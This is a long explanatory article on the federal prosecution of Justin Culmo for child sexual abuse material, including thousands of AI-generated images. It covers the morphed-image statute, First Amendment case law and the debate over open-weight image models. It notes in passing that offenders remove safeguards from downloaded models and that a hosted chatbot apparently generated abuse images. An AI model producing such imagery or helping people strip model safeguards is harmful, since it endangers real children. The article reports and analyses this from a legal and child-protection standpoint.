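# The Justin Culmo case: AI-generated child abuse imagery and the Disney World photos

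## What did Justin Culmo do, and how did the case end?

In 2025, U.S. District Judge Virginia H. Covington sentenced Justin Ryan Culmo, of Oldsmar, Florida, to 75 years in federal prison for producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material. He had pleaded guilty to six counts, one of which covered altered imagery of a real child. He possessed about 8,500 images made with artificial intelligence (AI) and a far larger collection of other abuse material. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida, which prosecuted the case in Tampa, announced the sentence in *Oldsmar Man Sentenced To 75 Years*, a press release dated 22 May 2025 that does not give the hearing date.

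The case had drawn press attention in 2024, when Forbes reported that Culmo had photographed children at Walt Disney World and used the AI image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the photographs into abuse imagery. The charges, plea and sentence are official record, but the Disney World account relies on an unnamed source and does not appear in that release.

### Recorded, morphed and synthetic imagery

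Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. The term in US federal statutes is "child pornography", but many investigators and child-protection groups now avoid it because it makes evidence of a crime sound like adult entertainment.

Recorded abuse is the clearest case, because someone abused a child in front of a camera. A morphed image is a picture altered to show a real, recognisable child in sexual conduct. The conduct may never have happened, and the child may never have met the person who made the picture, but it still depicts that child, and its circulation can harm the child. A wholly synthetic image depicts no actual child.

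Generative AI can produce both morphed and wholly synthetic images. Fortune (2023) described both in a December report, which covered altered social media photographs of real teenagers and realistic explicit imagery of children who do not exist. The label "AI-generated" therefore doesn't specify whether an image shows a real child, and a good deal of US law depends on that. Prosecutors applied the label to all of Culmo's roughly 8,500 AI images and did not say in their announcements how many show a real child.

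An image generator is a program that produces new pictures from a user's instructions. What it can produce depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that its developers set by training it on existing images and their captions. Some companies keep the parameters on their own servers, so they can refuse requests, filter results and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download the model, then run and alter it on a home computer, where the developer can't see how it is used.

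Fortune (2023) reported in October that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI with its generator DALL-E, appeared to have had more success at blocking misuse, and that producers of abuse imagery favoured Stable Diffusion, which is openly available. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is mentioned repeatedly in coverage of the Culmo case. According to the AI Incident Database, Runway created that version, and Stability AI, which released the later versions, paid for the computing power to train it.

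### From arrest to sentence

Federal authorities arrested Culmo, then 39, on 26 September 2023. On 5 October, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced the arrest and a criminal complaint for production and distribution of CSAM (*Oldsmar Man Charged With Producing And Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2023). A complaint is a sworn document that lets federal prosecutors open a case before a grand jury has considered it. It must show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. A court ordered Culmo detained.

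Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), investigated the case. According to the complaint, investigators had linked Culmo to an online community whose members regularly produced, distributed and received CSAM through dark web sites, which can be reached only through an anonymity network. The sites he used had no other purpose. The announcement contains nothing about AI, but it includes an appeal for anyone who might have been a victim of Culmo, or who knew of one, to contact HSI. The office repeated the appeal at the end of the month. HSI evidently thought there might be children it had not yet identified.

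The U.S. Attorney's Office announced Culmo's indictment on 30 October 2023, about a month after his arrest, in *Oldsmar Man Indicted For Producing, Distributing, And Possessing Child Sexual Abuse Material*. He faced three counts of production, one of distribution and one of possession. None of the five was for AI images, and the announcement doesn't explain why. Investigators may not have had time to search all his devices, which included 14 hard drives that he eventually forfeited. Or prosecutors may have known about the AI images and chosen to begin with the recorded abuse, which already carried heavy penalties.

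Nearly a year later, Culmo was reportedly still pleading not guilty, with a jury trial set for October 2024, according to *Man Allegedly Filmed Kids at Disney World With GoPro* (3 September 2024) from PetaPixel, a photography news site. He pleaded guilty on 5 December 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office listed the counts, now six, the next day in *Oldsmar Man Pleads Guilty To Producing And Distributing Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

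| Charge | Counts in the October 2023 indictment | Counts in the December 2024 plea | Prison term for each count, as announced in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of CSAM | 3 | 3 | 15 to 30 years |
| Distribution of CSAM | 1 | 1 | 5 to 20 years |
| Possession of CSAM | 1 | 1 | Up to 20 years |
| Production of CSAM that is "an adapted or modified depiction of a minor" | 0 | 1 | Not announced |

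The added count covers the AI images, under a federal provision on altered pictures of real children. The official announcements do not state when or how prosecutors added it. If the press was right that there was no AI charge at the start of September 2024, prosecutors added it in the three months before the plea. Forbes had published its story shortly before, but the announcements do not link the story to the new count, and new counts are often part of plea bargaining.

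The AI count may not have affected Culmo's sentence at all. The three production counts in the original indictment allowed up to 30 years each, or 90 years if a judge ordered the terms to run consecutively, and all five original counts together allowed 130. The court could therefore have imposed 75 years even before prosecutors charged Culmo over an AI image. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced only the total sentence, so its announcement doesn't show how many years Judge Covington attached to the altered imagery. When Culmo pleaded guilty, the office gave his maximum penalty as life in prison, which differs little from 75 years for a man of 40. Its 2023 announcement had not mentioned a life sentence, and the office did not identify the count or provision that allowed one.

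Judge Covington also ordered Culmo to forfeit 58 items of equipment. Besides the hard drives, these included 13 cameras, five computers, three phones and two encryption keys. The rest were mostly smaller storage media and players. The sentencing announcement doesn't mention restitution to the victims or an appeal. This is weak evidence that there was neither, because a press release issued around sentencing would normally come too early to report an appeal, and courts can decide restitution after they set the prison term.

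### The abuse and the collection

According to court documents that the U.S. Attorney's Office relied on at sentencing, Culmo filmed himself sexually abusing dozens of children over 11 years and distributed the recordings on dark web sites. The prosecution centered on these acts. Five of the six counts were in place before any charge over altered imagery, and the case would have looked much the same in court without AI.

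At sentencing, the office said he had nearly 86,000 images and 845 videos of CSAM, plus approximately 8,500 AI-generated images. The December 2024 plea announcement gave the number of images as "85,00", a misprint that could stand for 8,500 or 85,000. ICE repeated the error in *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to Producing, Distributing, Creating Thousands of Images* (2024). The sentencing figure shows that 85,000 was meant.

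All three totals describe what Culmo possessed, though people have sometimes read them as totals of what he made. When he pleaded guilty, prosecutors wrote that he had "produced thousands of images" with generative AI. He could have made all 8,500, or made fewer and collected the rest from others. Some of the 86,000 photographs may also have come from others, since he traded in a community that existed to circulate such material, and the announcements do not state what share he produced.

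The published record does not establish whether Culmo distributed the AI images, though he may well have. The full headline of the sentencing release couples "Producing And Distributing" with AI-generated images, but the body describes him distributing only recordings of abuse he committed. The single distribution count dates from the 2023 indictment, before any AI charge. Apart from the headline and the total, the release mentions AI only in a quote from John Condon, the special agent in charge of HSI in Tampa, who condemned Culmo for exploiting children "with both real and AI-generated imagery".

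### The Disney World report

All the information about the theme park comes from a 2024 Forbes article. This account relies on later reports of that article, chiefly PetaPixel's and a fuller one from the theme park site Inside the Magic, *Disney World Guest Admits to Taking Images at Florida Park*. Both report that Culmo used a GoPro, a small action camera, to photograph children visiting Disney World, and that after his arrest he confessed to having made thousands of illegal images from those pictures with Stable Diffusion. By then he had been "one of about 20 high-priority targets" for child exploitation detectives around the world for more than a decade.

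Forbes learned this indirectly. In early August 2024 federal agents presented the case to a group of Australian law enforcement officers, and an unnamed source later passed on details of the presentation to Forbes. The agents were in a position to know what they had found, which is a good reason to trust their account. But as far as the later reports show, the published account isn't based on any document from the case, and details could have changed each time the story was retold. The U.S. Attorney's Office declined to comment further when Forbes asked. Forbes did quote one named source, Jim Cole, a former Department of Homeland Security agent who had tracked Culmo's activity online and who also criticised Stable Diffusion's lack of safeguards. In the remarks that the two sites reproduce, Cole condemns the conduct in general terms and does not describe the park or the camera.

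Disney told Forbes that investigators had not contacted the company about the alleged activity at its resort. Agents who had the suspect, his devices and, reportedly, his confession could have built their case without Disney's help, so this is little reason to doubt the story, although some readers did. Disney's statement does imply that, up to that point, investigators had given the park no information it could have passed on to visitors.

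The four releases from the U.S. Attorney's Office and ICE's account of the plea do not mention Disney, a GoPro or Stable Diffusion. The omission is not a denial, since prosecutors may have had good reason to leave out a location that could alarm many families or help someone identify a child. The plea confirms that Culmo produced altered imagery of a real minor, and the announcements confirm that he used generative AI to make thousands of images. Only press reports identify the program he used, the camera, and where he took the source photographs, and the claim that the park photographs account for thousands of the images also comes only from the press. The software version is uncertain too, because PetaPixel refers only to Stable Diffusion, while Inside the Magic moves from the general name to version 1.5 without quite stating that Culmo used it.

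Some details in the press accounts conflict with the record or with each other. PetaPixel and Inside the Magic, following Forbes, date the arrest to "mid-2023", but the U.S. Attorney's Office gives 26 September. The error is small, but it suggests that the date came from the source's memory rather than the court papers. PetaPixel also places the confession before the arrest in one sentence and after it in another, while Inside the Magic places it after. None of the official announcements mention a confession. Culmo was maintaining a not-guilty plea at the time, which does not rule out a confession, because defendants who have talked to agents often plead not guilty at first while their lawyers test the evidence or negotiate.

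Inside the Magic and PetaPixel also say the indictment alleges secret filming of minors. The U.S. Attorney's Office did not mention this in its summary of the charges, although a production count could cover it. Neither site connects the allegation with Disney World, and it does not officially confirm the park story.

Forbes reported that prosecutors had not charged Culmo with producing AI-generated CSAM, which was true in late summer 2024. By December, he had pleaded guilty to a count that covered the AI images. Articles that repeat the earlier report are still online and may lead readers to think those images went unpunished.

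## Which law covered the AI images, and why did it matter that the children were real?

Before Culmo's plea, prosecutors added a count for an "adapted or modified depiction of a minor", wording taken from paragraph (a)(7) of § 2252A of the U.S. Code. Congress added that paragraph in 2008, well before modern image generators, and it doesn't mention AI. It would apply equally to someone who altered a photograph by hand. The picture must show a real child whom someone could recognise. This requirement gave prosecutors an extra element to prove, but it also made the charge much easier to defend against a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects some sexual images of children who do not exist.

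### What prosecutors had to prove

Paragraph (a)(7) makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, or produce with intent to distribute, "child pornography" that is an adapted or modified depiction of an "identifiable minor". The offence must also have some link to interstate or foreign commerce, a common element of federal crimes. The U.S. Code defines both quoted terms in *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*.

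The statutory definition of "child pornography" includes recorded abuse, under subparagraph (8)(A), and computer images that an ordinary viewer could not tell apart from it, under (8)(B). Morphed images come under (8)(C), which covers any picture that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to take part in sexual conduct. Paragraph (a)(7) omits the word "created", so a defence lawyer might argue that it does not cover an entirely new picture in a child's likeness. If Culmo started from photographs, as Forbes reported, his images easily fit this narrower wording. He pleaded guilty, so no court had to consider the point.

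An identifiable minor is someone who was under 18 when the picture was made or altered, or whose image as a minor was used to make or alter it. The definition therefore covers adults whose childhood photographs were used. The person must also be "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

Under the definition, prosecutors do not have to prove "the actual identity of the identifiable minor", so the law can cover strangers photographed in a park. If the Disney World account is right, Culmo probably never knew the names of the children he photographed, and investigators may never learn them. Altered pictures of those children are still covered if each child is recognisable as a real person, which a prosecutor could presumably show by putting the source photograph beside the altered one. Even when investigators know a child's name,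 § 2252A lets the government keep it out of evidence in most cases. If the government asks, the judge must then tell the jury to draw no inference from the name's absence.

If a generator uses a real child's photograph but produces a face that nobody could connect with that child, the image falls outside (8)(C). Some of Culmo's roughly 8,500 AI images may have fallen outside it for this reason, but prosecutors needed only one image in which a real child was recognizable to support the count.

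Paragraph (a)(7) also doesn't cover a person who makes a morphed image purely for private use. The U.S. Attorney's Office described Culmo's count as production, so his plea implies that he made at least one such image intending to distribute it. The office didn't state this directly in its announcements, and intending to distribute an image doesn't mean that he sent it to anyone.

Prosecutors could also have used the ordinary offences of distributing and possessing child pornography, because the general definition of child pornography includes morphed images. The main production statute, the basis for Culmo's three original production counts, fits less well. It applies to a person who uses a child in sexual conduct in order to record it, and someone who photographs a child in a park and later alters the picture has not obviously done that.

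### How little the AI count added to the possible sentence

The prison terms prosecutors announced in 2023 for the original five counts match those the U.S. Code sets for a defendant with no relevant prior conviction. The 20-year maximum for possession applies only if an image involved a prepubescent child or one under 12; otherwise the maximum is 10 years. The maximum for the added count, under (a)(7), is 15 years.

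| Charge | Counts | Maximum for each count | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of CSAM | 3 | 30 years | 90 years |
| Distribution of CSAM | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Possession of CSAM | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| Production of a morphed image | 1 | 15 years | 15 years |
| All counts | 6 | | 145 years |

The AI count made up about a tenth of the possible prison time. A judge could have punished it with only a fine, while each of the other production counts carried a mandatory minimum of 15 years in prison.

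Judge Covington could have reached the 75-year sentence in several ways. She could have imposed consecutive 25-year terms on the three original production counts and run every other term concurrently. She could also have imposed two 30-year terms and one 15-year term consecutively, and the 15-year term might have been for the AI images. In any case, the AI count can't account for more than 15 of the 75 years.

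The U.S. Attorney's Office gave Culmo's maximum as life, although none of the six counts carries life for a first offender. Section 2252A does allow a life term for a "child exploitation enterprise", meaning a series of felonies against more than one victim, committed with at least three other people. Culmo's dark web community makes that charge conceivable, but it is not among the counts he admitted. Prior convictions can also raise the maximum, but the office's 2023 figures were for a defendant with none. The most likely explanation is that the office was describing the practical effect. Federal sentencing guidelines can recommend life for conduct this serious, and they direct judges to run terms consecutively when no single count allows enough time.

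### Why a real child's face changes the constitutional position

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*, material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But in *Stanley v. Georgia*, in 1969, the Court ruled that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his own home.

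The Court treats recorded abuse more strictly. A federal appeals court reviewed the history in an August 2026 opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the justices held that states could ban the sale of CSAM whether or not it was obscene, because making it exploits a child and each new copy adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) let states ban possession at home too. The Court distinguished Stanley's case, in which Georgia had tried to protect his mind from his own films, because Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for CSAM.

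In 1996, Congress went further and banned images that only appeared to show a minor, even if no child was involved in making them. On 16 April 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban for images made without actual minors, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Child Pornography*. *Ferber* had relied on the abuse involved in production, and making a wholly synthetic image involves none. The 1996 law also was not limited to obscene material.

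The justices distinguished morphed images, saying that they "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*. The Court did not rule on the ban on morphed images because the challengers had not contested it. Congress kept that ban when it rewrote the law in 2003. Defendants facing most charges under § 2252A can now defend themselves by showing that no actual minor was used, but Congress expressly denied that defence in morphed-image cases.

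Four federal appeals courts have since upheld liability for morphed images, in *United States v. Hotaling* (Second Circuit, 2011), *Doe v. Boland* (Sixth Circuit, 2012), *United States v. Anderson* (Eighth Circuit, 2014) and *United States v. Mecham* (Fifth Circuit, 2020). No one in these cases had sexually abused the child to make the picture. The courts relied instead on the damage that a lasting, realistic picture can do to the reputation and emotional well-being of the child it appears to show.

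*Boland* is the case closest to the Disney World story because the two children were strangers to the man who altered their photographs. He was a lawyer and expert witness who made the images as exhibits for the defence in criminal cases, but the Sixth Circuit still upheld $300,000 in damages for the children. Section 2252A lets people harmed by such offences sue, but this is little help to a family that never learns a picture exists.

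The courts disagree about the legal reasoning. The Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits treated morphed images as outside First Amendment protection. The Eighth Circuit was more cautious and applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, because the Supreme Court had by then described CSAM as a special category due to its link to an underlying crime of abuse. The Eighth Circuit still upheld the law because protecting the child was a compelling interest and no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

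The Eighth Circuit's caution seems reasonable. When a stranger's child never learns of a picture and nobody who sees it knows the child, the harm to reputation is still only a risk. This difficulty is greatest when the defendant has kept the image to himself. It is smaller under (a)(7), which requires distribution or an intent to distribute, because a child has no practical way to recall a picture once it circulates. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Florida, does not appear to have decided the question, and Culmo's plea gave it no occasion to do so.

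### *Anderegg* and the protection of synthetic images at home

Prosecutors in Wisconsin alleged that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, had used Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children and had sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, Instagram's owner, reported the account in October 2023. Culmo's sixth count depended on the children being real, but in Anderegg's case the government conceded that the charged images did not depict any actual child and could not be linked to one.

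It therefore relied on § 1466A, a 2003 obscenity statute that applies even if the child does not exist. Anderegg faced charges of production, distribution, transfer to a minor under 16, and possession. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed that the First Amendment barred the possession charge on these facts.

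The government's first argument was that *Stanley* did not apply to a crime that used interstate commerce. It planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce element gives Congress its power to legislate, but the government wanted to punish possession at home and had conceded that it would rely only on that possession for this count. The government's second argument was that *Stanley* covered only obscenity that shows adults. The court found that the decision had rested on the privacy of the home, whatever the films contained.

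The remaining arguments concerned harm to real children, and the Supreme Court had rejected a version of each in 2002:

- **Grooming.** Offenders may show such images to children to draw them into abuse. The 2002 answer was that the government can't ban speech because someone might misuse it later.
- **Encouragement.** Synthetic images may make abuse seem normal to the people who view them. The Supreme Court had asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to actual abuse, and the Seventh Circuit found that the government had repeated its old case without adding to it.
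- **The market.** A ban might reduce demand for recorded abuse. The justices had thought this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images sold just as well.
- **Proof.** Realistic fakes make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child, and investigators may spend time searching for children who do not exist. The 2002 decision did not allow the government to suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

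The second of these is an empirical claim, and the Seventh Circuit looked briefly at the research and found it inconclusive. It cited a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission in which 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence. That overlap is large, but it doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the commission had reported that most research did not find that viewing CSAM, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. Both reports cover people convicted of child pornography offences in general, so their findings may not apply to users of synthetic images.

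Technical change has done more to strengthen the fourth argument. Judge Lee, who wrote the main opinion, returned to it in a concurrence that Judge Kolar joined, so two of the panel's three judges asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. Lee pointed out that Justice Thomas had anticipated the problem in 2002, when he wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made the laws against real abuse impossible to enforce. Lee also raised the possibility, which the government had not, that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for recorded abuse to train models on, since researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major AI training dataset. That would revive the market concern from *Osborne*, but the record in the case contained too little evidence for the court to assess it.

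Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, have also urged the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the Court in 2002 could not have imagined AI-made CSAM at scale, and that its reasoning should at least be reconsidered. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wrote in November that *Anderegg* showed that the Court needs to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography. The government ordinarily has 90 days to seek Supreme Court review, so the deadline was 23 November 2026 unless it asked for a rehearing or more time, and it is unclear whether it did.

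The critics have a good case for reconsideration, but *Anderegg* leaves a narrower practical gap than it may seem. A person who generates an image at home both produces and possesses it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* limits that charge too. The ruling would not have helped Culmo on his sixth count, because it concerns images that show no actual child.

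The penalties do not rise with the harm to real children. According to the U.S. Code (2010), producing an obscene image under § 1466A carries the penalties in § 2252A(b)(1), which are 5 to 20 years. Anderegg, whose images showed no real child, therefore faces a mandatory minimum on his production charge if convicted, while Culmo faced no mandatory minimum for altering pictures of a real child. Because Culmo's pictures showed a real child, prosecutors could bring a charge that did not require proof of obscenity and was therefore easier to defend.

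### Two other prosecutions

A federal court in Culmo's district has punished possession of obscene AI images. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, announced in *Texas Man Sentenced To Federal Prison For Creating AI Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) that Daniel Weatherly had received two years in prison and three years of supervised release. He had made the images with a phone app, but his offence was possessing an obscene depiction of a minor. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, more than a year and a half before *Anderegg*. A defendant in Wisconsin could now contest such a charge if he had kept the images at home and they showed no real child, but judges in Florida are free to disagree with the Seventh Circuit.

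Culmo had also abused dozens of children and distributed recordings of the abuse, so the gap between two years and 75 doesn't measure the difference between synthetic and morphed images. A case in Pennsylvania may eventually allow a better comparison. Thrasher (2026), in *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI*, reported on 4 December that a 67-year-old man had admitted in federal court to using AI to make abuse images with the faces of four real children. According to KYW Newsradio's *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI to create CSAM images* (2026), the children have been identified. The federal definition does not require this, but it allows their families to learn what happened and consider a civil claim. If the man's sentence covers only the altered images, it will be a much better guide than Culmo's to how severely a federal judge punishes morphing by itself.

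## What does the case show about openly released image models?

Jim Cole, the former Homeland Security agent who had tracked Culmo online, partly blamed the software. He told Forbes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has "no built-in safeguards" and that offenders therefore "use it almost exclusively". Inside the Magic reported his remark along with Stability AI's earlier reply to Forbes that it was not responsible for that version because Runway had released it.

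Cole spent 25 years investigating child exploitation, according to PetaPixel, so his view of what offenders use deserves weight. But his claim is about offenders in general, and only press reports connect Culmo with Stable Diffusion. Runway released version 1.5, the model he reportedly used, in October 2022, less than a year before his arrest and long after he began recording abuse, so it did not make him an offender. It may have let him extend the harm to children he never touched. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn cited him for this reason in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), to show that offenders can take their source pictures from children's daily lives offline as well as from social media.

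Both parts of Cole's remark are slightly overstated. The Associated Press called the model "lightly filtered", which implies some filtering. Thorn found in 2024 that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the most popular way to make AI-generated CSAM in dark web communities, but it also knew of other models that could produce it.

Stability AI's reply is accurate but incomplete. According to Thorn, the company supplied the computing power, and both it and Hugging Face, the website that later hosted the model, helped fund LAION-5B, the index of images from which the training data came. Runway was building on work with a research group at a Munich university. Each contributor could truthfully point to another's role.

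### Why a developer cannot recall a released model

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse users' requests, keep records, and report users. McDowell (2026) wrote in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that Runway now scans what users upload to its hosted service, looks for attempts to create abuse imagery, and has staff review whatever the system flags. In 2025, Runway sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

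Runway can't do any of this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a downloaded copy runs without connecting to the company, so Runway has nothing to filter or log. Runway also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Removing the model from a website only stops new downloads from that site, and a safer version replaces the old one only if the user chooses to switch.

Usage rules have the same weakness. Stability AI told NBC News for *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* that it had always prohibited people from using its models to create or edit CSAM. A company can close an account for breaking such a rule, but someone running the model on their own computer doesn't need an account.

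### The abuse images in the training data

One possible reason the model can produce this material is that it learned from images of real abuse. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the image dataset LAION-5B included hundreds of known CSAM images, some from mainstream social media sites. The researchers did not view any abuse content. They mainly used software that reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of CSAM already known to child-protection organisations. They reported the matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

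The study found at least 1,008 such images, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That is roughly one in five million of the index's entries. The true number could be higher, because fingerprint matching misses abuse images that nobody has reported before.

The Stanford study established that developers had trained image generators on data from an index containing CSAM, but not that the model owed its abilities to those images. Showing that would require training the same model without them and comparing the two. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), two outside researchers wrote that models can create this material because they have seen examples of it, which is a stronger claim than the Stanford count supports. Thorn has since warned that removing CSAM from training data is not enough, because a model may combine what it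 learned from lawful pictures. A cleaner dataset therefore might not have stopped Culmo, but there is still a strong reason to remove CSAM, since the children in those images have an interest in nobody using their abuse to build a product.

### How the model left Hugging Face

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline as soon as the Stanford study came out. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on Hugging Face for another eight months and was still the most popular image generator there. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, counted more than six million downloads in one month, although one user can account for many downloads.

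In May 2024, a California technology-policy group contacted Thorn about an essay that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner planned to write on the model's misuse. Harris and Willner asked Hugging Face and a second hosting site why they still offered it. A Hugging Face spokesperson did not answer directly but said that the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a version of the model that suppresses inappropriate images. Runway did not respond.

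The model disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Hugging Face told the researchers that it had not removed the model. The next day Runway said it had done so itself, as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Harris and Willner thought that their questions had prompted the removal. It came days after Harris had written to Runway, which supports their view. Runway's explanation could also be true, because a company can stop maintaining a model that millions still download, but in the words ABC News quoted, Runway did not say when it had made the plan. Runway had other reasons for concern that week. French authorities had just charged the head of the messaging app Telegram in a case that partly concerned CSAM, and LAION was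 about to publish a cleaned index with more than 2,000 suspect links removed.

So far there is no evidence that the Culmo case contributed to the removal. The link to the Forbes story is dated 30 August, the day after. A reporter could have contacted Runway earlier, but neither Runway's quoted statement nor the researchers' article mentions Culmo.

The model remained available after the removal. The second hosting site kept it, and a spokesperson told the researchers that the site would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and Stanford had published such evidence in June 2023. By the summer of 2026, other users had put copies back on Hugging Face.

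### Would safer releases be enough?

Offenders still use Stable Diffusion 1.5. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, listed it as one of the three most popular base models among people who make AI-generated CSAM on the dark web, in a paper sent to EU governments in March 2026. The other two are newer open-weight models, one from Stability AI and one from Black Forest Labs, which was founded by former Stability AI engineers. Offenders generally use modified versions of all three.

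This is hard to reconcile with Cole's explanation. If offenders had chosen version 1.5 only because it lacked safeguards, its better-protected successors should have had little appeal. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had put "robust safeguards", including filtered training data, into its later models, yet one of those models is on Europol's list. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* had already pointed out, in discussing a 2023 update to the program, that users of an open model can remove its protections or go back to an older version. The decisive feature seems to be that people can download and change the model, which is true of both version 1.5 and its successors. Safeguards still hinder anyone who uses the model as released, but they offer much less protection against a committed offender or someone who gets an altered copy from one.

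That is a serious argument against releasing such models at all, but a ban would also sacrifice the benefits of openness. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, calls open models offenders' tool of choice, but accepts in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open technology supports legitimate research and innovation. In the Stanford study, for example, outsiders could search LAION-5B for abuse images because it was public, which they can't do with a company's private dataset. Openness also lets people build safer variants, like the one Hugging Face recommended, and most of those six million monthly downloads were presumably for lawful purposes.

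A ban would also do very little about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which can no longer be recalled. The case for restriction is stronger for models not yet released. The IWF reports that open models are several months behind the best hosted ones and that the gap is narrowing, so each new release may permanently give offenders a more capable model.

Thorn has proposed a compromise. It wants companies that release open-weight models to apply the safeguards they use on closed ones, such as cleaning the training data and documenting tests for misuse. It also wants them to invest in protections that survive later tampering. Europol's findings suggest that the compromise depends mainly on these protections, which are still a research problem.

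These proposals grew out of Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments that Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human launched in April 2024. The first ten signatories included Stability AI, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories promised to develop, release and maintain their models with child safety in mind and to report on their progress. Runway was not among the first ten but now describes its approach as closely aligned with the Safety by Design principles.

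Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that in the first year, companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, and platforms removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. The companies supplied these figures, and Thorn did not verify them. There is also no total number of attempts to compare them with, so they don't show what share got through.

The results were weakest on the measures that matter most for a case like Culmo's. Almost no open releases carried durable marks that would let investigators trace a picture to the model that made it, and hosting sites did not consistently check models before offering them. The second hosting site that Harris and Willner contacted declined to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 four months after signing the commitments.

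### What hosted services catch and what they miss

Keeping a model on company servers does not guarantee that it will refuse to produce abuse images. In July 2026, police in Broward County, Florida, arrested a 25-year-old man whom they accuse of using AI to create 29 abuse images, apparently from photographs of real children. According to Batchelor (2026), in *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images*, the lead came from employees of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, who had viewed the images and reported them to NCMEC. NCMEC passed the tip to a Florida task force in May.

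If Grok made the images, as the report implies, its safeguards failed up to 29 times. But xAI had a record of what the user had done, and detectives made an arrest about two months after they received the tip. The US Department of Justice announced in 2024 that Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin engineer accused of using Stable Diffusion, came to the authorities' attention through Instagram's report. If he had kept his images to himself, no company could have noticed them. Nothing on the public record suggests that Culmo's use of an image generator gave investigators a lead. They had been looking for him for years because of what he did on the dark web.

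IWF analysts have seen dark web users warn one another off hosted services for fear of being traced, and some forums ban members who use them. This supports the view that logging deters people, but it also means careful offenders will rarely appear in the hosted companies' reports. The offenders who do appear may be mostly careless or inexperienced.

Some hosted services make little attempt to prevent abuse. The IWF has criticised companies for launching image tools without adequate safeguards. In December 2023, the social media analysts Graphika found dozens of commercial websites that create fake nude images from ordinary photographs, many of them running on open models. The operator of such a site could block requests and report users, but has a financial reason not to. Central control therefore protects children only if the company is willing to take these steps.

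### How much AI-generated material is there?

Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The rise came entirely from video. The foundation counted 3,443 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

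In October, Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF had found 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. In its March report, the foundation had described AI-generated material as a relatively small share of all the CSAM it handles.

Its earliest figures are hard to compare with these. For a 2023 report, its analysts examined more than 11,000 AI images that users had posted on one dark web forum in a single month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The annual totals cover what members of the public report and what analysts find elsewhere, so a change in them can reflect where people looked as well as how much offenders made.

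These counts exclude images that stay on a private computer. Culmo alone had about 8,500 AI-generated images, more than the IWF's total of images and videos for 2025. The comparison is rough, because the IWF counts only realistic material and prosecutors did not publish how they had classified his images. Even so, a few collections that size could hold more AI-generated material than the IWF finds in a year.

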